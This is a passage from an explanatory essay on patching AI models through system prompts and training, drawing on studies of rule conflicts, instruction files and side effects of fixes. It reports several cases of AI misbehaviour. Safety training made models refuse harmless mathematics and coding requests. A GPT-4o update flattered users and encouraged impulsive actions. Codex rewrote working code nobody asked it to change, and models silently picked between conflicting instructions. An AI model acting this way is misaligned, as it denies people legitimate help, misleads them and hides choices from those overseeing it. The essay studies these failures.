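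The same GPT-5.5 fails more than half of Vasileva's prompts with seven rules. One reason for the difference is that Arize measured the share of required words included, so a report missing 50 of 5,000 words still scores 99%. The rules also differ in kind. A rule to include a word is satisfied once the model writes it, while a limit on the number of sentences can still be broken in the last line. The number of rules in a prompt is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model will follow them unless one also knows what they require.

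Kutomanov argues that even compatible formatting rules constrain the same text, so each one makes the task harder, and a falling success rate does not show how many rules a model can keep track of. He therefore tried to design a rule that could serve as a unit of measurement. In his test, the model receives a meaningless string of words and a list of replacements, such as "stone" for every "lake". No replacement makes another harder to carry out. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, it kept that accuracy only up to 18 or 19 rules. For this model at least, a longer list lowers reliability even when the rules are unrelated. With 37 rules and 95% accuracy, only about 15% of the texts would be entirely correct if each rule applied once and failures were independent.

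None of these tests includes a model released after the summer of 2026, and newer models probably follow each rule more reliably. If the rate for each rule rose from 99% to 99.9%, the share of answers that follow all 50 rules in a prompt would rise from 60% to 95%. A model upgrade can therefore reduce the failures caused by a long list of patches without anyone editing the prompt.

### What unnecessary rules cost coding agents

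Many programmers keep a file of instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md, alongside their code. Li, Kashiwa and colleagues (2025) examined 2,303 of these files in *Agent READMEs* and found that they grow through frequent, small additions, much as patched system prompts do.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether the files help in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. Four coding agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 projects whose programmers had written such a file. Each agent attempted each task with that file, with an agent-generated file, and with none. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from better-known projects, with a generated file or none.

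The files made little difference to how many tasks the agents solved. Files written by programmers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, while generated files lowered it by 2 points on the same projects and by 0.5 on the better-known projects. All three differences could easily be due to chance. The increase in cost was much clearer, at 20% to 23% for generated files and up to 19% for those written by programmers.

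The agents mostly did the extra work that the file asked for. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. This extra work seldom helped them solve the task.

GPT-5.2 also wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning when it had a file. Gloaguen and colleagues hypothesize that the additional instructions make the tasks harder, but a model might also reason for longer because it has more steps to carry out. They found that file length had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that each added line does a little more harm.

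The instructions may still have been useful. The study counted a task as solved if the finished code passed its tests, and a rule about naming or style can be worth having without affecting any test. Most of the files also contained a project overview, which is not a corrective rule and did not help the agents find the relevant code any sooner.

Other researchers got different results, especially on cost. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness on three Python projects, but the study was too small to rule out a gain of about 10 points. One way of supplying the instructions did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) mentions one evaluation in which rules files improved success and another in which they reduced running time and output. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), one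 study found that the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as not to reorganize unrelated code. Such prohibitions look a lot like behavior patches, so Gloaguen's averages don't show that developers should delete them.

### From formatting rules to behavior rules

Most of the evidence so far comes from rules that apply to every answer. Many behavior patches apply only in certain situations, such as the section on song lyrics in Fable 5.1's prompt. Suppose a rule applies in a fraction *q* of conversations, the model follows it in a fraction *p* of those, and it wrongly applies the rule in a fraction *f* of the others. The chance that the rule causes no problem in a given conversation is

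$$1 - q(1-p) - (1-q)f$$

Suppose a model has 40 rules that each apply in one conversation out of ten, with *p* at 99%. If the model never applies a rule in the wrong place, each rule has a 99.9% chance of causing no problem, and 96% of conversations go entirely right. If it wrongly applies each rule in 1% of the other conversations (*f* = 1%), the share of conversations that go entirely right falls back to 67%. With conditional rules, that share therefore depends heavily on *f*, which the formatting tests can't measure because their rules always apply.

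Tests with more realistic instructions are less precise, but they suggest that the problem extends beyond counting words. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions from real AI agents, which averaged 1,723 words and about twelve constraints, some of them conditional and others about style or tool use. According to Kutomanov's review of earlier research, even the best model fully met fewer than 30% of these instructions. A model that met each of twelve constraints independently 90% of the time would meet all of them about 28% of the time. For behavior rules, Kutomanov cites OpenAI's figures for how often its models' answers comply with the company's own specification, which range from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those figures compare models rather than lists of different lengths, so they don't show the effect of adding a rule.

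A system prompt also has to work throughout a conversation. In one experiment that Kutomanov describes, models had to follow rules, taken from real conversations, for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single rule and by more than 38% with several. However, another model graded the answers and wrongly rejected 11.5% of the correct ones.

Graders can also be too lenient. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to prompts with ten rules, it passed 66% of them, while their program passed 21%. Developers need a person or a model to judge behavior such as flattery, because no program can check it reliably. If they use a similarly lenient model, they may not notice that their prompt is getting worse.

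Counting only perfect answers can also exaggerate the harm. An answer that breaks one formatting rule out of twelve may still be useful, but a single breach of a rule about self-harm can be serious. When a prompt contains both kinds of rule, the main concern is whether the minor ones make the model less reliable on the important ones. Vasileva warns that an attacker might add many formatting demands to crowd out safety rules, but this is a guess because the benchmark contains no safety rules. Some evidence suggests that a minor rule can damage the main task. In another study in Kutomanov's review, adding a requirement about the form of the answer reduced one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

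## How patches contradict, duplicate and mask one another

Developers write patches months apart and in response to different complaints, so one patch can contradict another, duplicate it, or hide whether it works. Network engineers have a similar problem with firewall rules, and they have defined the possible interactions precisely enough for a program to find them.

### Definitions from firewalls

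A firewall controls which packets of data may enter or leave a network. It checks each packet against an ordered list of rules and applies the first rule that matches, which either allows or blocks the packet. A large company may have hundreds of rules that different administrators wrote at different times. In *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls*, Al-Shaer and Hamed (2004) set out to identify all the ways such rules can go wrong. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) restated the definitions in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*. Suppose rule A comes before rule B, and let *M*(A) and *M*(B) be the sets of packets they match.

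- A shadows B if the two take different actions and A matches every packet that B does, so that *M*(B) ⊆ *M*(A). B then never takes effect.
- B generalizes A if they take different actions and B matches all of A's packets and others besides, so that *M*(A) ⊂ *M*(B). A then works as an exception to B.
- A and B are correlated if they take different actions and each matches some, but not all, of the other's packets. A decides what happens to the shared packets only because it comes first.
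- A rule is redundant if deleting it would change nothing, for example because A takes the same action as B and already matches all of B's packets.
- A rule is irrelevant if it matches no packet that could ever reach the firewall.

If firewall rule A blocks all traffic from a computer and a later rule B allows web traffic from it, A shadows B and the web traffic never gets through. If the administrator swaps the two rules, the web traffic passes and the firewall blocks the rest. Al-Shaer and colleagues count shadowing and redundancy as errors but generalization only as a warning, since administrators often write exceptions on purpose. They also proved that any two rules are related in exactly one of five basic ways, which lets a program check every pair.

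### Where natural language breaks the definitions

These definitions rely on a strict order, exact descriptions and a choice of only two actions. Prompts have none of these.

A model reads the whole prompt before it answers, rather than stopping at the first matching rule. Shadowing and generalization differ only in rule order, so the distinction mostly disappears in a prompt. If one line forbids discussing drug doses and another allows the model to read out the dose on a label, most readers would treat the permission as an exception, whichever line comes first.

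Nobody can list all the situations that a phrase such as "when the user seems upset" covers, so people may disagree about whether two rules overlap. Some rules conflict only on certain tasks. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) found such a pair in the prompt for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The agent has to write a sentence before every tool call and keep its output under three lines. It can do both when a task takes one tool call but not when it takes ten.

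Deleting one copy of a repeated instruction may make a model follow the remaining copy less often, whereas deleting a redundant firewall rule never changes what the firewall does.

Looser definitions still work for patches if they refer to each patch's scope, the situations where the developer means it to apply. The examples are invented.

| Interaction | Condition | Two-rule example |
|---|---|---|
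| Direct contradiction | The scopes are the same, and no answer satisfies both rules | "End every answer with a question." / "Never end an answer with a question." |
| Partial overlap | The scopes share some situations, and in some of those no answer satisfies both rules | "Answer children in under 50 words." / "Give full safety instructions for any medicine." |
| Redundancy | One rule already requires everything the other does | "Never quote song lyrics." / "Never quote lyrics from recent songs." |
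| Unreachable rule | One rule prevents the situations in which the other would apply | "Never search the web." / "If search results disagree, trust the newest." |
| Unclear priority | The rules conflict, and nothing in the prompt settles which one prevails | "IMPORTANT: Keep answers short." / "IMPORTANT: Explain every step." |
| Masking | One rule hides the effect or the failure of the other | "Keep answers under 60 words." / "Never close by offering more help." |

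A pair of rules can fit several rows, since most contradictions also have unclear priority. A developer can settle the priority by specifying which rule prevails, without changing either one.

Direct contradictions occur in practice. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files for coding agents in 100 popular software projects. One file has instructions to place new components in packages/ui/components and, further down, to create them in packages/components. A language model flagged conflicting instructions in 28 of the files and a researcher confirmed 16 of these, but it is not known how many conflicts the model missed.

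Of those 16 files, 13 had at least 200 lines, compared with 42 of the 100 files overall. One likely reason is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of rules. A list of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten rules make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

### Masking

Masking is harder to find than a contradiction because the two rules can be compatible. In the last example in the table, a model with neither rule might close 40% of its answers by offering more help. The length limit alone would cut that to 5%, because short answers leave little room for such offers. The invented figures below compare a ban on closing offers that works fairly well with one that has no effect.

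| Rules in the prompt | Closing offers if the ban works | Closing offers if the model ignores the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| Ban only | 10% | 40% |
| Length limit only | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 4% | 5% |

A developer whose prompt contains both a length limit and a ban on closing offers sees such offers in 4% of answers if the ban works and 5% if it doesn't, so the developer can hardly tell whether it works. If a colleague later removes the length limit, the rate rises to 10% with a working ban and 40% with one that doesn't work. In the second case, the developer may blame the longer answers, although the ban never worked.

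More generally, let *f* be the failure rate with a given set of rules. Rule A masks the effect of rule B when

$$f(A) - f(A, B) \ll f(\varnothing) - f(B)$$

that is, when adding B helps much less with A in place than without it. This is also how masking can defeat a test that removes one line at a time.

Patches in different places can also mask each other. An output filter that deletes a forbidden word hides that the model still writes it. OpenAI's instruction against goblins in its coding tool has a similar effect, since users can't tell from the tool's answers whether the model has lost the habit or is only following the prompt.

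### Checking Claude Code's prompt pair by pair

Mason's study, published in March 2026 and corrected in October, is the most systematic search for such interactions in a real system prompt. Mason extracted the 1,490-line prompt of Claude Code version 2.1.50, divided it into 56 blocks, and labeled each block by subject, scope and type, such as requirement, prohibition or information.

Mason then defined five checks to run on pairs of blocks:

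1. One block requires what the other forbids.
2. Both cover the same matter in different words.
3. Their markers of importance leave it unclear which prevails.
4. One depends on the other without mentioning it.
5. The same text appears in both.

An ordinary program can look for repeated text and priority markers, but the other checks need a language model. Running all five checks on every pair of blocks would take about 15,680 evaluations (56 × 56 × 5), but this total counts each pair twice and compares each block with itself. Without those repeats, there are 7,700 checks. Mason reduced the number to between 100 and 200 by comparing only blocks with a common scope and suitable types. For example, there is no need to compare a prohibition about commits with a rule about emoji.

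The analysis found 21 problems:

| Problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the to-do list, but never use it when committing code |
| Overlapping scope | 13 | Read a file before editing it, in three places with slightly different wording |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Run steps in parallel, but commit code in a fixed order |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, and another rule forbids editing files through the command line |

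All four contradictions follow the same pattern, which Claude Code's to-do list illustrates. The agent has a tool called TodoWrite for listing the steps of a task and ticking them off. The general instructions tell it to use the tool always and very frequently, but the instructions for committing code (saving a set of changes) and for opening a pull request (proposing that others accept them) tell it never to. An agent committing code therefore has to break one of these instructions.

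Mason rates these contradictions as critical, meaning they are bound to cause incorrect behavior. That rating is probably too severe. Committing code is one task among many, so in firewall terms the conflict is a generalization, which Al-Shaer and colleagues treat only as a warning. A reader would naturally take the narrow prohibition as an exception to the broad rule, and Anthropic may have intended that. The defect is that the broad rule uses the word "always" and doesn't mention the exception.

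The 13 overlaps are a better example of debt. The three versions of the rule about reading files agree, so they do no harm yet. But a developer changing the rule has to find and edit all three. That extra work is interest in Cunningham's original sense, and missing one version creates a contradiction.

In a separate exercise, Mason asked a series of language models to read the prompts of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI and note anything interesting. They produced 152 findings for 27 cents. One finding is that part of Gemini CLI may defeat an instruction elsewhere in the software. Gemini CLI lets users save preferences, but when a conversation gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that has no field for them. Mason writes that Google independently confirmed this problem, but the evidence for that is weak. Google's bug report was about the summarizing getting stuck in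 a loop, and the repair did not touch saved preferences.

The October corrections all concern this second exercise:

- Mason had reported stopping only after three models in a row saw no point in continuing. That was true for Claude Code, but for the other two prompts Mason stopped after one.
- The original paper offered human review and agreement between models as safeguards against invented findings. Mason had recorded no verdicts on individual findings, and had told each model not to repeat earlier ones, so the models could not confirm one another.
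- Mason had concluded that different models notice different kinds of problem. That is now only a hypothesis, because the instruction not to repeat findings would make any series of models diverge.

The finding of 21 problems in Claude Code's prompt still holds, but it depends on one person's labels, and Mason has not measured how many real problems the checks miss. The main limitation is that Mason analyzed the prompts' text without running the agents, so the study shows that the prompt contains inconsistent instructions, but not that they ever made Claude Code behave worse. The checks also can't find masking, which depends on how often the model fails rather than on how the rules are worded.

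### Conflicts between principles in a specification

Specifications, which developers use to produce and grade training examples, also contain conflicts. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for these conflicts by testing how models behave. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph without caveats promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs.

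Zhang and colleagues put over 300,000 such requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model rated each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The disagreement among a set of models *M* on request *x* was the larger of two standard deviations,

$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

where *r* is model *i*'s rating on value *v*. In more than 70,000 cases most of the models diverged substantially.

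The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three models judged the answers by majority vote. One of them, o3, was also among the five being tested. The researchers reasoned that if five very different answers all fail, the specification may leave no acceptable answer. All five failed on 0.7% of the requests where the models disagreed least, 1.1% of a random sample, and 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most.

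One conflict is between the principle of assuming that users have good intentions and the restrictions on dangerous information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone who means harm, refusing breaks the principle and answering breaks the restrictions.

These percentages don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every request to force a choice. All five models may also fail for a reason they have in common, since they share a developer and much of their training. The results also depend partly on which model judges the answers. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with about 36%. The three agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). For example, when a science curriculum left out evolution at a parent's request, o3 accepted it because it contained nothing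 false, and Claude rejected it for omitting a well-established theory.

That disagreement matters for patches because developers also use models to grade answers during training. If a new principle is ambiguous, one grader may reward an answer that another would penalize, so the same principle trains the model in contradictory ways.

### What models do when instructions conflict

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice contradictions and whether they mention them. It used 100 writing tasks with several constraints each and added new constraints that contradicted the existing ones. One email, for example, had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

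When the researchers asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, the better models usually knew. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 87% and GPT-4o 85%. (The F1 score combines the share of real conflicts a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. About half the instructions contained a conflict, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 67%.)

The models reported conflicts much less often when they had to do the task. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases, satisfying some constraints and breaking others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict 45% of the time, usually to ask which constraint the user wanted. In the conflicts that He and colleagues tested for order effects, models tended to obey the later constraint, whereas a firewall typically applies the first rule that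 matches.

The researchers also tried their own patch, a prompt telling the model to look for conflicts and ask about them. It cut GPT-4o's silent answers from 97% to 4%, but GPT-4o then reported a conflict in 40% of the instructions that had none.

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and medium-sized models a system prompt with two opposing roles of equal rank, such as advising as a buyer and as a seller. When asked directly, the models identified the roles as incompatible in 72% of cases. In ordinary tasks, their answers stated this only 22% of the time and hinted at some tension in another 36%. These models are old by now, but some newer ones behave similarly.

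The model took one side in 45% of the answers. On questions about buying and selling, it sided with the buyer in 48% of answers and with the seller in 14%, although the prompt was neutral. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 35% still leaned one way. If a developer adds a rule to balance an earlier one, the model may therefore consistently favor one of the two.

Conflicts are usually settled by giving the developer's system prompt more authority than the user's message, but this doesn't work for every model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of opposing instructions. It compared how often a model obeyed a rule in the system prompt when the user gave a contrary one with how often it obeyed the first of the two rules when both came from the user. Moving the rule into the system prompt raised compliance by 19 to 45 percentage points in three models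 and lowered it by 15 to 29 points in three others. The same pair of patches can therefore have opposite results when the model changes.

### Whether capable models settle conflicts sensibly

A developer could reply that this matters little, because a capable model usually works out what the prompt's writer wanted. People cope with inconsistent instructions every day, and Claude Code was a useful product even though its prompt contained all 21 problems Mason identified.

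In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote with the comment "// @tracked", explaining that an audit system needed it. In some sessions, a second file forbade comments of that kind inside functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 63.7% of functions without the second file and 64.1% with it, so the contradiction made no detectable difference.

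The model may have sensibly treated the audit comment as an exception to a general style rule. But McMillan measured compliance with only one of the two rules. Every function that contained the comment broke the other rule, so a developer who had added the ban on comments as a patch would have seen it fail about 64% of the time. The tested rule was also trivial, and the model did not follow it in over a third of functions even when nothing contradicted it.

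Some newer agents are very good at noticing conflicts. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code followed another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the discrepancy in 79 of 80 runs, while Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned it in only 2 of 80. The Claude Code result counts against Mason's thesis that the agent that resolves a conflict can't also detect it.

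The agents followed the file in 90% of their choices. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Following the file was not unreasonable in itself, since the agents had not been told which source was out of date. Rewriting the code was more serious because it broke working code to settle a question nobody had asked Codex to settle.

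The companies that make these agents don't rely on the models' judgment either. Anthropic warns in Claude Code's documentation that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", and recommends checking instruction files periodically for conflicts. According to *Prompting tips for coding with GPT-5*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5 can struggle with conflicting directives, so developers should check that their rules are consistent. OpenAI also recommends looking for conflicting instructions when GPT-5.1 misbehaves.

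The reply is therefore strongest where one rule is plainly an exception to another, as with Claude Code's to-do list. It is weaker where two rules have equal standing, because models often choose between them without reporting it, and the choice can depend on the model, the wording and the order. Even a sensible choice is a problem for the developer if it goes unreported, because the prompt appears to work and nobody corrects it. The next model may then choose differently.

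Stating the priority can help a lot. When Xu and Wu added a one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code and report any discrepancy, 91% of choices matched the code, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Codex stopped rewriting code, and every test passed. But the instruction is itself a patch, and Xu and Wu tested it only where the file was out of date. If a team has just adopted a new convention and has not yet updated its code, agents that follow the instruction will keep writing in the old style.

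## How fixes made in training spread beyond their target

Training a model to fix one habit can change other habits that nobody was checking, because it adjusts weights that the model also uses for everything else it writes. The developer supplies example answers or scores, with no written description of when the fix applies. A line in a system prompt does include that description, although the model sometimes applies the line in the wrong place.

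### Shared weights and shared traits

Each step of training moves the weights slightly in the direction that makes some chosen answer *a* more likely. Call that direction *g*(*a*), and let *g*(*b*) be the direction that would do the same for another answer *b*, perhaps to an unrelated question. A small step of size η toward *a* changes the log-probability of *b* by about

$$\Delta \log p(b) \approx \eta \, g(a) \cdot g(b)$$

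The product is positive if the two answers need similar changes to the weights, near zero if they need unrelated changes, and negative if they need opposite ones. The developer chooses *a* but has little control over which other answers change with it.

Reinforcement learning can also spread a patch because a score applies to a whole answer. Suppose a high-scoring answer is accurate, friendly and long, and compares a software bug to a gremlin. Training makes all four features a little more likely. Over many answers, this effect cancels out for features that are equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring answers. But training keeps strengthening any feature that is more common in the high-scoring ones, even if nobody meant to reward it.

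### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Training changes that look harmless individually can do damage together, as happened in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. For each major update, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April changes had each looked beneficial, but the combined model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

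One change was a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

A simple sum shows how new signals could together cancel the primary signal's preference for candor, which is roughly what OpenAI believes happened. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one. Two new signals favor the flattering answer, one by 0.20 and the other by 0.15. With either new signal alone, the candid answer still wins. With both, it loses:

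$$0.30 - 0.20 - 0.15 = -0.05$$

Even a small lead can have a large effect on behavior. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalize the model for moving away from its earlier behavior. Suppose this penalty has strength β and the earlier model wrote both answers equally often. Training that reaches its optimum then makes the candid answer *e*^(lead/β) times as likely as the flattering one. The table uses β = 0.05, and all the inputs are invented.

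| Signals in use | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| Primary and first new signal | 0.10 | 12% |
| Primary and second new signal | 0.15 | 5% |
| All three | −0.05 | 73% |

A team that tests the two signals separately sees 12% and 5%, and might accept either. Neither result warns of 73%.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before releasing it. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery, even though its specification discouraged it. The company also gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new signal had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly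 off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

After making an emergency edit to the prompt and returning to the old model, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over personality and reliability problems, even when it can't measure them precisely.

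Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks OpenAI complicated its training faster than it improved its tests. Judging from outside the company, he infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward model's scores were too easy to raise when training GPT-4o. He rejects the suspicion, common among people he knows in the field, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose to keep users engaged.

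How much each change contributed remains uncertain. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from a few days earlier, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention a combination of changes. Neither post reports the result of leaving one change out of training, so the thumbs signal alone might have been enough to cause the failure.

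### What training for warmth does to accuracy

A controlled experiment published in July 2025 shows that a model can become more agreeable without any signal from user feedback. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original on questions with verifiable answers.

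The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers put the average increase at 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was almost 12 points.

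To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warmth itself seems to be responsible. A plausible reason is that people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind, so a model that learns from their writing may associate kindness with agreement.

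A developer relying on standard tests would probably have missed the damage. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects on the two models tested this way. A prompt patch can therefore also change behavior beyond its target, but the developer can delete it to restore the old behavior.

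### How goblins got into ordinary answers

OpenAI has published more measurements of its models' habit of mentioning goblins than of the flattery episode. The habit first became noticeable in November 2025, when OpenAI examined GPT-5.1's verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

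The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation connected them to the optional Nerdy personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without that personality. The personality's system prompt explains part of this, since it included instructions to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness.

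To find out whether training had added to the effect, OpenAI examined answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each reward signal, it compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers to the same task that contained neither. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

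OpenAI applied this signal only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions increased during training in answers written with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it, from a much lower starting point.

Example data can then carry a habit into later models. Developers often reuse a model's answers for supervised fine-tuning. If rewards made creature words more common in those answers, the next model learns the words as part of a good answer, even if nobody rewards them again. OpenAI searched the example data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

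GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to rely on a line in the prompt for its coding tool, Codex. The line, quoted in Willison (2026), forbids mentioning any animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, which is a much wider restriction than the observed failure called for. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the line.

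These measurements are good evidence that the Nerdy signal encouraged creature words, but the evidence that the habit spread from there to ordinary answers is less direct. Some other influence could also have made creature words more common everywhere and raised both rates in proportion, and OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the signal for comparison. Still, no other signal stood out in its audit, and the habit could plausibly have spread through the example data.

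The habit was also hard to detect with small tests. Before OpenAI explained the habit, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* described an attempt to provoke it by asking five GPT models short questions ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. The tester took the results as evidence against the theory that training on human feedback had caused the habit. But ten answers without a goblin rule out only a rate above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Traffic on LM Arena, a site where people compare models, did show the rise.

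### From a missing range of people to too many refusals

Google had an earlier and more public failure of this kind in February 2024. It had tuned the Gemini app's image generator so that a request for, say, football players would show people of various ethnicities. Three weeks after the feature launched, Google stopped it from generating images of people because some were inaccurate or offensive.

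Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes for the errors. Google's tuning to show a range of people did not account for requests that should not produce one, such as those set in a particular historical context. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The first patch lacked examples of where it should not apply, and the second problem looks like a safety patch that spread beyond its target. Raghavan gives no figures and doesn't specify how Google did the tuning, so the case is an example of overshooting but doesn't show how it happened.

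Later experiments do show how refusals spread. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3 that had been modified to refuse very little. They trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals and, to keep it useful, about 22,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The model learned to refuse harmful requests, but it also refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems, up from none, and 99.1% of database programming tasks, up from 0.8%.

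Xue and colleagues think refusals spread to harmless requests because harmful requests consist mostly of harmless words. One training request asked how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. A model that learns to refuse it may also associate refusal with filing cabinets, documents and phrases such as "explain the steps". To test this, the researchers removed the harmful intent from the training requests and kept the rest. After training on a mixture that gave more weight to the helpful answers, the model refused 71% of these cleaned-up requests. It refused 45% when the researchers rewrote them more loosely, moving the wording further from the training data.

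The cleaned-up requests also worked as a remedy. When the researchers replaced the 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 cleaned-up requests and helpful answers, refusals fell to 0.99% in mathematics and 5.4% in database programming. A few examples just outside the patch's intended scope were far more effective than many unrelated ones. However, the model complied with 8% of one set of harmful requests instead of 1.4%. It also still refused 59% of harmless requests chosen to look risky, compared with 17% before any safety training.

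The training method also mattered. With reinforcement learning and the same 22,000 ordinary examples, the model refused no mathematics problems but refused 98% of the harmless requests that looked risky. The extreme figures for mathematics therefore don't apply to safety training in general. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misclassify some answers.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that a single repeated sentence can cause much of the spread of refusals to harmless requests. They trained models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a response explaining why the request was dangerous. When each response also began with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. Without the stock refusal,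 it answered 71%. The model complied with 2% of harmful requests on one test whether or not the training responses included the stock refusal, but on another test, leaving it out raised compliance from 2% to 6%.

Even when Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", which isn't a refusal, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. Starting every response the same way may have made it easier for the model to link the whole response pattern to surface features of the request.

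In another version, Kim and Kim added the refusal only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained a particular word. When the word was "steal", the share of harmless "steal" questions the model answered fell from 64% to 52%. When it was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%. The effect also seems to have spread to questions about money, although Kim and Kim conclude that other topics were largely unaffected. The model answered 60% of harmless money questions without any refusal sentences, but only 42% when the sentences were attached to "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot" requests. With 50 questions per word, the difference is nine questions, but it appeared in all four versions. The "drug" version also improved results on some other topics.

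Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the weight changes themselves. Take a harmless question that resembles a harmful one. If training on harmful requests moves the weights in the direction *h*, the model's preference for refusing the harmless question over answering it changes by about

$$\eta \, h \cdot \big(g(\text{refuse}) - g(\text{answer})\big)$$

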